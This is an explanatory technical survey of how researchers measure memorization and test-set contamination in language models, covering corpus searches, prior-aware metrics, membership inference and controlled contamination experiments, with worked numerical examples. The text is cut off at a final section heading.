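A high completion rate on training text is weak evidence of memorization without a comparison to text the model wasn't trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat passages they put in the prompt. It reproduced 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages from newer Wikipedia articles. The model was copying the prompt, which a researcher who tested only the training passages could have mistaken for memorization.

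They then ran a realistic test on the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after that data ends. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to continue it exactly.

| Length of continuation | Training passages completed | False-positive rate from newer passages | False positives as a share of completions |
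|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

(The false-positive rates include one extra success as a precaution, so 0.04% represents a single passage. That passage turned out to have been in the training data after all.)

At 10 tokens, then, about a quarter of what looks like memorization can be explained by how well the model predicts text it has never seen. This is a reason for caution about OLMoTrace, whose matches were about this long, although it selects rare phrases and these passages were random.

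Tiwari and colleagues proposed a way to filter out predictable text without retraining and without finding newer text for comparison. Their prior-aware metric, published in February 2026, counts a training passage as memorized if it meets two conditions:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

Here p is the start of the passage, s is the continuation, and m and n are the thresholds. P(s) is the average probability that the model gives to s after unrelated prompts, which the researchers estimated with 5,000 random pieces of training text.

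One of their examples is "The murder was committed by", followed by "John Doe". Suppose the model gives "John Doe" a probability of 0.05 here and 0.001 after unrelated prompts. The ratio is 50. A phone number might also have a probability of 0.05 after its own prompt, but only 0.00000001 elsewhere, for a ratio of 5 million. With n set to 100, only the phone number would count as memorized. (These numbers are invented.)

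Tiwari and colleagues set m to 1% for 4-token names and 0.01% for 50-token continuations. For each model, they set n to the average ratio for text known to be easy to predict.

In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55% to 90% of the passages that met the first condition failed the second. Short names, many of them names of countries, politicians and celebrities, failed most often. The tests also included 1,000 passages that each occur only once in the Pile. Around 40% of those that met the first condition failed the second, so even when a passage occurs only once in the corpus, a model's completion of it didn't necessarily come from that occurrence.

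The metric works less well on the counting sequence. "10 x 4 = 40" almost never follows a random prompt but is nearly certain after the first three lines of the ten times table, so the ratio is very large and the metric would tend to count the sequence as memorized. The metric has the same problem with the idiom. It removes text that is common everywhere, but not text that is easy to predict from its own beginning. Setting n from easy text helps somewhat, but some of that text will still exceed n because n is an average.

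The evidence that the metric tracks counterfactual memorization is also weaker than it looks. Tiwari and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia text, left out one of 50 passages at a time, and found a correlation of 0.71 between counterfactual memorization and the logarithm of the ratio. But both measures subtract a term from the same number, the log-probability of the continuation in the model trained on the full dataset, and that shared number alone tends to make them correlate. If all three terms varied independently and with equal variance, the correlation would be 0.5. The researchers recommend the metric only for ranking passages.

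A method from May 2026 compares famous texts with obscure ones. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, defines what the paper calls lifted accuracy:

lifted accuracy = accuracy on a famous text − average accuracy on obscure texts

Nikolić tried to estimate the size of commercial models by testing how well they predict the words of famous texts, since larger models memorize more. The test used 37 famous texts and 4 obscure recent ones, with prompts of 4 to 24 words. Lifted accuracy is a model's accuracy on a famous text minus its average accuracy on the obscure ones. A model that predicts 60% of the words in *Alice in Wonderland* and 25% in the obscure texts would have a lifted accuracy of 35 points. The subtraction is meant to remove the model's general skill at prediction and leave what it gained from training on *Alice* many times.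 Because an average of four texts is a noisy baseline, the method also uses the unadjusted accuracy.

Lifted accuracy is also an imperfect measure of memorization because famous texts can differ from obscure ones in how predictable they are. One of the 37 is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where many articles begin "Everyone has the right to". A model could predict much of this repeated wording without having been trained on the declaration.

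Nikolić found that the order of difficulty of the famous texts was mostly the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.428 for the obscure texts. Nikolić takes this as evidence that all the models had similar exposure to the famous texts. But the order would also be similar if some texts were more repetitive than others, and a ranking of only four obscure texts can change a lot by chance. Cooper and colleagues have a better control because both halves of their comparison come from Wikipedia.

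### Verbatim text that the corpus does not contain

The opposite can also happen, when a model reproduces a passage that an exact search of its corpus would not find. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, demonstrated this by deleting passages and training again. (This Liu is not the one who built infini-gram.)

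Researchers trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it reproduced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents.

Next, they removed these 50-token passages from the corpus with filters of different strengths. The weakest filter deleted only exact copies. The others deleted any stretch of 50 tokens that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with a listed passage. Finally, they trained a new model from scratch on what was left and repeated the test. The last four columns show the share of the original passages that the new model still completed:

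| Parameters | Passages completed at first | Exact copies removed | 20-token overlaps removed | 10-token overlaps removed | 5-token overlaps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 million | 76,648 | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 774 million | 116,270 | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 175,813 | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, about 61,000 passages survived the removal of every exact copy, and about 1,650 survived the strictest filter.

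Most of the survivors in the first group depended on near-copies. The 20-token filter removed only about 0.6% of the corpus but eliminated four-fifths of these survivors. One was the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which the corpus still had in versions with "where in" for "wherein" or with a few words left out.

Other passages followed a template and repeated words from the prompt. When the prompt said that Wampsville, New York, has a total area of 1.0 square mile, the model converted this to 2.6 square kilometres and gave the same two figures for the land area. Many others came from a website that prints the title of each presentation twice, so the model only had to copy the title.

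With the strictest filter, most of the surviving passages were patterns such as the ten times table or the alphabet. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues confirmed the shift towards patterns in three ways. They tested whether the original GPT-2 could complete the same passages, ran the same test on another model trained on separate web text, and had Google's Gemini judge whether each passage continued a pattern. All three measures rose as the filters became stricter.

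One of the texts the model could still complete after the strictest filter was a numbered list of US presidents. The filter had deleted every stretch of training text that shared five tokens in a row with the list. The prompt stopped partway through John Adams's dates, and the model went on to Jefferson and Madison with the correct years. It couldn't have worked out those years by counting, so it presumably learned them from text in other formats. This is a modest example of going beyond n-gram lookup. The researchers found no cases of what they call creative generalization.

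They looked for sources by searching the corpus for passages within 20 edits of a survivor, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one token. They found such passages for every survivor they checked, but the search took so much computation that they report it for only six, none from the strictest filter. Twenty edits can also change much of a 50-token passage. For example, a description of a town in Mississippi matched one of a place in Maine that shared little except the template.

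The 5-token filter also removed about 31% of the corpus, so the results in the last column may be partly due to the model having less training data.

A second experiment showed that someone could exploit this weakness on purpose. The researchers further trained existing models on many altered versions of a recent text, none of which shared an n-gram of the chosen length with the original. Some models then reproduced the original word for word, and larger models generally did so more easily. A developer could therefore train a model to recite a text and still truthfully report that the training data shared no n-grams of that length with it. Reworded test questions can escape a contamination check in the same way. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue that changing the overlap measure would not fully solve this, because the training data was built using the original text.

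### Counting near-duplicates as training text

Cooper and colleagues object to describing the Sixth Amendment result as the completion of unseen text. The model had seen the amendment, only with small differences. They therefore count a passage as a member of the training data if the corpus contains anything close enough to it:

membership(s) = 1 if some training passage of the same length is within distance ε of s, and 0 otherwise

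The distance could be the number of edits. With ε = 0, only exact copies count, which is the rule behind the 40% figure. With ε = 5, a version of the amendment with one changed word also counts, so the model's completion counts as ordinary memorization of text in its training data.

This resolves the largest part of the apparent contradiction. It also makes it harder to call a passage unseen, because the researcher has to rule out near-copies as well. When Cooper and colleagues inspected their 5,000 newer Wikipedia passages, which served as controls, they found that 12 were in the training data after all. In the strictest setting of their probability-based test, a training passage counts as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than any of the controls, so one training passage among the controls can raise the threshold far too high. Removing the 12 raised the estimated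 rate of memorization from 0.44% to 3.06%.

Cooper and colleagues also say that the earlier study failed to remove near-duplicates from the passages it treated as unseen. That is true of the exact filter but not of the strictest one, the 5-token filter. Nine edits can split a 50-token passage into at most ten unchanged pieces with at least 41 tokens in total, so at least one piece has five or more tokens. The 5-token filter must therefore have removed everything within nine edits of a listed passage. About 1% of the passages still remained, and near-duplicate membership can't explain those unless ε is 10 or more, a fifth of the passage length.

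When text follows a predictable pattern, comparing how a model handles training text and newer text is a better test of memorization than looking for a corpus match. A model will continue a new times table as easily as one from its training data, so completing the latter is not evidence of memorization.

No value of ε is obviously right. A small value misses more heavily edited passages, and a large one would count the Maine description as a copy of the Mississippi one. Counting edits also treats all tokens alike, so changing one digit of a phone number is a single edit even though it produces a different phone number.

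### Errors in both directions

A corpus search overstates memorization when it finds text that the model would have produced without having memorized it, such as short phrases, templates, counting sequences and words copied from the prompt. The 5-token filter deleted 31% of the corpus, and most of that text probably had little to do with the passages on the list, which suggests how common such matches are. Predictable text can also inflate distributional memorization.

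A corpus search understates memorization when it misses the source. An exact search, for example, misses a near-copy that differs by one word. An ∞-gram model is less fragile because it can match the near-copy up to the changed word and again soon after it. Both methods miss facts that the language model learned from other wordings.

Checking a model's output also misses text the model has memorized but rarely writes. Cooper and colleagues measured this kind of memorization by calculating the probability that Llama 3.1 70B gives to each successive 50-token stretch of a novel. The control for *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the model's training data, was a 2025 novel by the same author. After they removed quotations from older works, no stretch of the newer book had a probability above 10⁻²¹. This corresponds to an average probability of about 38% per token, so it is less extreme than it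 sounds.

Stretches above this level covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But at a probability of 10⁻²¹, a model would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of producing the stretch at least once. With 100,000 attempts per stretch, only 12.3% of the book would be likely to appear word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose counting text as extractably memorized only if it is more probable than comparable unseen text and has a realistic chance of appearing in the model's output. The threshold comes from a single control book, so it has no guaranteed error rate, but the gap between 68.5% and 12.3% is large.

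Requiring longer matches excludes more of the predictable text but also misses more of the altered copies. With 10-token matches, a quarter of OLMo's apparent memorization was no better than its performance on unseen articles. With 50-token matches, that share fell to about 5%, but filtering out exact 50-token matches still left enough near-copies and patterns in the corpus for a new model to complete 40% of the deleted passages.

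## Searching training text for test questions

If a model's training text contained the questions from a benchmark, a high score on that benchmark may come partly from recalling the answers. Researchers call this overlap contamination, and the most direct way to look for it is to search the corpus for the questions. As in the previous section, such a search can overstate or understate what a model has memorized.

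### Cutting a question into pieces

A search for a whole question would miss any copy that differs by a single character. Xu and colleagues therefore used infini-gram mini to search for pieces of it. Their program takes a piece of 50 characters starting at each word, so neighbouring pieces overlap. One MMLU question begins "Increasing the credit period from 30 to 60 days, in response". Its first two pieces are:

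- "Increasing the credit period from 30 to 60 days, i"
- "the credit period from 30 to 60 days, in response "

The overlap score is the share of pieces that occur anywhere in the corpus:

score = (pieces that occur at least once) / (all pieces)

A question is clean if it scores below 20%, dirty if it scores 80% or more, and suspicious in between. Xu and colleagues took these thresholds from Meta's report on Llama 2.

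Take a question of 38 words with five letters each. It has 227 characters with spaces, which gives 30 pieces. Here is how it would score if the corpus contained different versions of it and no other matching text:

| What the corpus contains | Pieces found | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 30 | 100% | Dirty |
| A copy with one different word in the middle | 21 | 70% | Suspicious |
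| A copy with two different words, far apart | 12 | 40% | Suspicious |
| A copy with three different words, evenly spaced | 3 | 10% | Clean |

Each different word spoils the nine pieces that include it. A clean label therefore doesn't rule out a lightly edited copy.

### Results for 24 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues checked up to 1,000 entries from each of 24 benchmarks. The table shows the share of dirty entries for eight of these benchmarks in each of four text collections. The Pile dates from 2020, DCLM-baseline has web text up to 2022, and the other two are Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025.

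| Benchmark | Subject | Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl | Next crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% | 33.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% | 4.0% |
| MMLU | 57 academic subjects | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| AIME-2024 | Competition mathematics | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
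| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 10% for AIME-2024 is three of 30 questions, and the next crawl contained only one. Some of the zeros are uninformative because text from 2022 can't contain questions from a 2024 exam. HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two commonsense benchmarks from 2019, also had no dirty entries in any of the four collections. But 34% of the HellaSwag entries were suspicious in DCLM-baseline, so its zero depends on the threshold for counting an entry as dirty.

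The SQuAD figure is less serious than it looks because, for reading-comprehension benchmarks, the program searched for the passage and not the question. SQuAD passages come from Wikipedia, and the model gets the passage during the test anyway, so a copy on the web doesn't necessarily reveal an answer.

The leaks had ordinary causes. The AIME questions were on a website that publishes the exams, and a blog post had quoted a GPQA question as an example. Most of the GSM8K matches came from another dataset, which reuses the questions but adds deliberate mistakes to the worked solutions to test whether models can detect them.

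A leaked question is more useful to a model if the answer is next to it. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sort the dirty entries into four groups:

| | Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer present in the benchmark's own form | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58.0% |
| Answer present in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
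| False positive | 3.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

(The columns add up to 97% or 98%.) Most of the false positives were very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which appeared in an unrelated dialogue.

These shares are rough. GPT-4o mini was given only one excerpt of about 850 characters for each entry, so it would miss an answer further down the page. But SQuAD answers are phrases from the passage, so almost any copy of the passage contains the answer. SQuAD and a similar benchmark, CoQA, account for nearly 30% of the dirty entries in DCLM-baseline, so they may have inflated the 82.6% figure.

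### Reworded questions and changed numbers

Yoneda and colleagues ran a similar check with SoftMatcha 2, which also finds near matches. They split questions into ten-token pieces and counted a piece as found if the corpus contained a phrase with a similarity score of at least 0.6 to it. They called a question dirty if at least 80% of its pieces were found.

Exact search of FineWeb-Edu flagged 338 (13.2%) of 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks, and soft search flagged another 36. The researchers read all 36 and judged that 29 were real matches, of which 18 were reworded questions and 11 had changed numbers.

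The rewording was often slight, such as an added comma. One MMLU question asks how direct current differs from alternating current and breaks off at "in dc, charges flow". FineWeb-Edu has almost the same sentence, but it continues "in one direction", which gives away the answer.

Contamination is harder to judge when the training text contains a test question with different numbers. One question in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11 (the answer is 18). The corpus has the same problem with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by the solution. A model that repeated the corpus answer, 79, would get the MATH question wrong. To benefit, it would have to apply the same steps to new numbers, which is much of what the benchmark is supposed to test. I would count this as weaker contamination than a leaked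 answer, and perhaps as ordinary study material.

The 29 extra cases add only about 9% to the 338 that exact search found. But SoftMatcha 2 can't find completely rewritten questions.

### On the web, in the training data, in the score

Reports of contamination often fail to distinguish three claims: that a question is on the web, that it was in a particular model's training data, and that its presence there raised the model's score.

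The searches above show that many test questions are on the web. The 27.7% figure for MMLU also applies to the training data of any model trained on all of DCLM-baseline, but other developers select and filter web text differently, so it may not hold for their training data.

When a model's training data is open, outsiders can search it for test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues did this for Olmo 3, a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They found that the reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported results on this benchmark and has since fixed the error.

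Even that doesn't establish how much the copies raised Olmo 3's score. A model may learn nothing useful from a question that appears once among trillions of training tokens, or it may be able to solve the question without having trained on it.

### Scores with and without the flagged questions

The cheapest way to estimate the effect on scores is to remove the flagged questions and see how much the score drops. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call this drop the estimated performance gain:

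gain = score on the whole benchmark − score on the clean questions

Suppose a search flags 400 of 1,000 questions, and a model gets 80% of those right but 60% of the others. Its overall score is 68%, so the estimated gain from the flagged questions is 8 points.

Singh and colleagues applied this to 13 benchmarks, using Meta's first LLaMA models and the Pythia models. The largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, gained an estimated 18 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. The largest Pythia models gained roughly 2 to 8 points on the benchmarks where there was any effect. A high overlap rate doesn't show that a model gained from the overlap. Up to about half of the questions in COPA and SIQA, two commonsense benchmarks, overlapped with the training data, but no model had a significant gain on either.

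They also compared four ways of scoring overlap. The best one used only the longest match between a question and the corpus, as a share of the question's length. The other three added up all the matches, so stock phrases from unrelated documents could make a question look contaminated. Only the longest-match score showed significant gains from contamination on MATH, GSM8K and MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Requiring matches of more than eight tokens, or more than one occurrence in the corpus, missed questions where contamination seemed to help. The best threshold also varied between models and benchmarks.

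Singh and colleagues acknowledge that these gains are correlational. Questions that appear on many web pages may be easier. Big Bench Hard combines many different tasks, and if the flagged questions came mostly from the easier tasks, removing them would lower the score even without contamination.

For each model and benchmark, Singh and colleagues picked the threshold at which the gain was most statistically significant. As with Nguyen's n-gram rules, choosing the threshold after seeing the results tends to make the effect look larger.

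One of their examples shows how little a match can contain. A GSM8K question asks how many of 650 wheels will be left after Henry assembles 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles. The longest match in the training data was "cars and 73 motorcycles.", from a text with 84 cars instead of 57. Only the two larger of the four LLaMA models answered correctly. Singh and colleagues think the match is unlikely to be a false positive, but the fragment contains neither the question nor the answer, and larger models are better at arithmetic anyway.

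### Adding test questions on purpose

An experiment can avoid these problems by adding randomly chosen test questions to the training data. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, did this with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data and added others 4 to 144 times each, at random positions. The table shows the accuracy of two of their models:

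| Parameters | Questions kept out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Because the questions the models saw were chosen at random, these differences can't be explained by those questions being easier. Four copies raised the larger model's accuracy by more than 15 points. In preliminary tests, a single copy often changed accuracy by only one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

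These models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers now commonly use at least ten times as many. When Bordt and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter model on 15 times as much text, 12 copies no longer had a measurable effect. They also added four copies of benchmark questions partway through the training of OLMo-7B, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had shrunk to about 2 points.

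In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They trained the models in pairs, adding test questions and other texts to the training data of only one model in each pair. How well a model memorized a text depended on how often the text appeared relative to the size of the corpus. Models could also forget a text that appeared only early in training.

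The number of copies therefore means little by itself. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, with solutions, to the training data of small models. Accuracy stayed close to that of uncontaminated models with ten copies or fewer, but jumped at around 100 copies. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model trained on about 7 billion, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training text. The same share of a 15-trillion-token corpus would require more than 200,000 copies.

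Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems or changed their numbers. Accuracy fell to almost zero, even for models trained on the originals 316 times, so these models had memorized solutions without learning to solve the problems. This may not hold for larger models. The largest in this experiment had 344 million parameters, and without contamination these models could solve almost none of the problems, so they had little mathematical skill that training on the test problems could improve.

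The memorized solutions were also easily disrupted. MATH requires a written solution, and one wrong token can lead a model away from the text it memorized. When Schaeffer and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 instead of decoding greedily, the accuracy of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40. The accuracy of models trained on ten copies or fewer only halved.

Contamination late in training leaves less time for forgetting. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of six benchmarks. The model's average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% after fine-tuning on 15,000 ordinary examples. But fine-tuning on 1.2 million ordinary examples, with no test questions, raised the average to 61.2%. The contaminated model solved only 40% of the AIME 2025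 problems, although it had just trained on all of them three times.

### Training on the same problem in other words

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for what they call semantic duplicates, which are training examples that teach a model all it needs to solve a test question, even if the wording differs. For an MBPP problem about flattening a nested list, they found a different Python function that does the same thing.

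Researchers turned all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data into vectors and retrieved the closest matches for each test question. They then used Google's Gemini models to classify whether the matches were duplicates. By this measure, every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site.

Standard filters would have removed very few of the duplicates. A check for shared 50-character strings, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the tested filters together caught 10.9% and 0.6%.

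The CodeForces figure depends heavily on the accuracy of the judge. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 1.4% across 100 matches per problem would flag 76% of problems even if none had a real duplicate. In a comparison with human labels, the first Gemini model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. A stronger model then rechecked every pair the first had accepted, so the 76% relies on that second check. The MBPP result is more reliable, because about 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates, far more than a 5.5% error rate could produce. It is also less surprising, since almost any large collection of Python code will contain a function that flattens a list.

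To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. They took 125 MuSR questions, had each one rewritten four times, and mixed the resulting 500 examples with 9,500 ordinary ones. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 and two Qwen models on this mixture and compared them with models fine-tuned on ordinary examples alone. The models fine-tuned on the mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on another 125 MuSR questions, which had no rewritten versions in the training data.

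If duplicates of some questions also raise the score on the clean questions, subtracting the clean questions' score underestimates the performance gain.

It is less clear whether the 10 points are a distortion, because the models may have become better at this kind of puzzle, which is a real if narrow ability. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain that doesn't extend to related benchmarks shallow generalization. Olmo 3 didn't improve on a second set of detective puzzles, but it scored close to chance there before and after, so the test could easily have missed an improvement. In a separate experiment, rewritten MBPP problems raised the score on HumanEval from 55% to 67%, which looks like a broader gain in programming skill.

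The amount of contamination may also be unrealistic for MuSR, because Spiesberger and colleagues estimated the rate from MBPP and found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained on ordinary examples got worse, falling from 57% to 51% on the questions without duplicates. The researchers conclude that benchmark gains are partly shallow, "not that they are illusory", and warn against using their results to debunk language models' abilities.

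*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes that developers add some test questions to the training data a known number of times, measure how much this helps the model, and use the result to correct contaminated scores. The paper tests the method on the Hubble models, using the uncontaminated model in each pair to get the true score. Outsiders can't use this method because the questions have to be in place before training.

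### When the corpus is secret

If a developer doesn't publish its training data, outsiders can only look for signs of it in the model's behaviour. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduces one that needs only the text a model generates, so it works on commercial models.

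The program gives the model the first half of a text and samples 50 or 100 continuations. It compares each one with the real second half and calculates the coverage:

coverage = (words of the real text that lie in a shared run of at least L words) / (all words of the real text)

Suppose the real text is "sat on the mat and ate the fish", the model writes "sat on the rug and ate the fish", and L is 3. The shared runs are "sat on the" and "and ate the fish", which cover seven of the eight words, so the coverage is 0.875. The program keeps the highest coverage among all the continuations because a model may reproduce a memorized text only occasionally. If that coverage exceeds a threshold, the program predicts that the text was in the training data.

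Hallinan and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Here are the results for several versions of GPT-3.5 and for the newer GPT-4o:

| Texts to tell apart | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
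| Famous books and books published after 2023 | 0.84–0.91 | not tested |
| Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and from after March 2024 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.83 |
| Old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles | 0.58–0.64 | 0.55 |

The first two comparisons are easier than they should be. A model is likely to be better at continuing an article about events before its training ended, even if it never saw that article. Comparing two versions of the same article removes most of this advantage, and the result for GPT-4o falls from 0.83 to near chance. But that comparison may be too strict, because the two versions can share many sentences, and a model trained on the old version could reproduce much of the new one.

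Hallinan and colleagues conclude that newer models such as GPT-4o are more resistant to the attack. This is true of the last row, but in the row above it the attack works much better on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5.

OpenAI hasn't published the training data for these models, so the researchers had to assume that old Wikipedia articles and famous books were in it. For Tülu, a family of models with public fine-tuning data, coverage gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.85. But the texts from outside the training data came from different datasets, so differences in style could have helped tell the two groups apart.

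Benchmark questions are difficult for this attack because many are only a sentence or two long, which leaves little text to compare. A model can also continue a predictable question without having seen it, as with the times tables in the previous section. At an AUROC of about 0.6, a question from the training data would score lower than one from outside it about 40% of the time, so the attack can't reliably identify individual leaked questions.

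## Using a lookup baseline to evaluate capabilities

The tools for finding contamination can also help to measure how much of a model's score comes from something other than lookup. An evaluation of this kind has four steps:

1. Run a lookup baseline on the same questions as the model, and record whether each of them got each question right.
2. Search the corpus for the closest match to each question, including near matches, and sort the questions by how close the match is.
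3. Compare the model's accuracy on matched and unmatched questions of equal difficulty.
4. Report which questions only the model got right, especially those without a match.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. In the invented example from the previous section, a search flagged 400 of 1,000 questions, and the model got 80% of those right but only 60% of the others. It is tempting to attribute the 20-point gap to recall. But easy questions might simply be more common on the web. These results (also invented) would produce the same gap:

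| | Matched questions | Unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 270 of 300 right (90%) | 135 of 150 right (90%) |
| Hard | 50 of 100 right (50%) | 225 of 450 right (50%) |
| All | 320 of 400 right (80%) | 360 of 600 right (60%) |

At each level of difficulty, the model does equally well on questions with and without a match. It scores higher on matched questions overall only because three-quarters of them are easy, compared with a quarter of the unmatched ones.

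Unequal difficulty can also hide a real effect. Suppose instead that 300 of the 400 matched questions are hard, but only 150 of the 600 unmatched ones. Suppose also that a match raises accuracy from 90% to 95% on easy questions and from 50% to 65% on hard ones. The model then gets 72.5% of the matched questions right and 80% of the unmatched ones, as if the matching text had done harm. Comparing like with like corrects this:

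adjusted gap = Σ over difficulty levels (share of all questions at that level × gap at that level)

Easy questions make up 55% of this test, so the adjusted gap is 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × 15 = 9.5 points in favour of the matched questions.

Difficulty has to be measured independently of the model's own answers, for example by the share of people who answer correctly. However, people may also find a widely published question easier because they have seen it before. Each group also needs enough questions, because with only 100 hard matched questions, as in the table, a gap of up to about 11 points could be due to chance.

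For the fourth step, suppose the questions in the table require written answers, and the lookup baseline gets 250 of them right:

| | Matched questions | Unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 180 | 40 |
| Only the model right | 140 | 320 |
| Only the baseline right | 20 | 10 |
| Neither right | 60 | 230 |

The 320 unmatched questions that only the model got right are the best evidence that it goes beyond lookup, though some of them may appear in the corpus in a reworded form that the search missed. The 140 matched questions that only the model got right are weaker evidence, because the model may have recalled an answer that the corpus states in words the baseline couldn't use. An evaluation should therefore report the two numbers separately.

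### Ciphers of equal difficulty

Another way to control for difficulty is to build pairs of tasks that require the same steps but differ in how common they are. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, turns "cat" into "png". A shift of 12 is no harder to decode, but rot-13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text because people use it to hide spoilers in online forums.

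GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, correctly decoded at least half of the messages encoded with each of the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13), but fewer than 3% of those encoded with any other shift. If it had learned a general method, we would expect similar accuracy on all shifts.

Accuracy also depended on how likely the answer was. GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

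Even the 13% is hard to explain by n-gram lookup. An n-gram table could decode the sentence about dogs only if the corpus contained the rot-13 version followed by the plain text, which probably nobody has published. A dictionary of encoded words might work, but a program would still have to look up each word and combine the results, which an n-gram table doesn't do.

McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why GPT-4 could decode new messages and still do better on likely ones:

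P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a decoded sentence fits the cipher, and the second measures how likely that sentence is to occur in English. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every sentence except the right one, so the second doesn't affect which sentence is chosen. A model estimates the first factor imprecisely, which leaves several candidates, and the second factor then favours the most ordinary one.

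For example, one message read "their names were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed", which differs by one letter. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model assigned "chanted" a fit of 0.9 and "changed" a fit of 0.1, but assigned "changed" 100 times the likelihood in English. Multiplying fit by relative likelihood gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 × 100 = 10 for "changed", so "changed" gets a probability of 92%. A model can thus go well beyond lookup and still rely on word frequency when it is uncertain.

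A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview on the cipher. The model's accuracy was much higher but still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

The follow-up also found that easy questions can hide the effect of a task's frequency. At first, o1 seemed to sort words equally well into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, although reverse order is the rarer task. When every word began with "i", which made sorting harder, o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order. It also formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens on the second letters. Comparing matched and unmatched questions is therefore not very informative when the model gets nearly all of them right, unless the comparison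 also measures effort, such as the number of tokens used.

### Languages invented for the test

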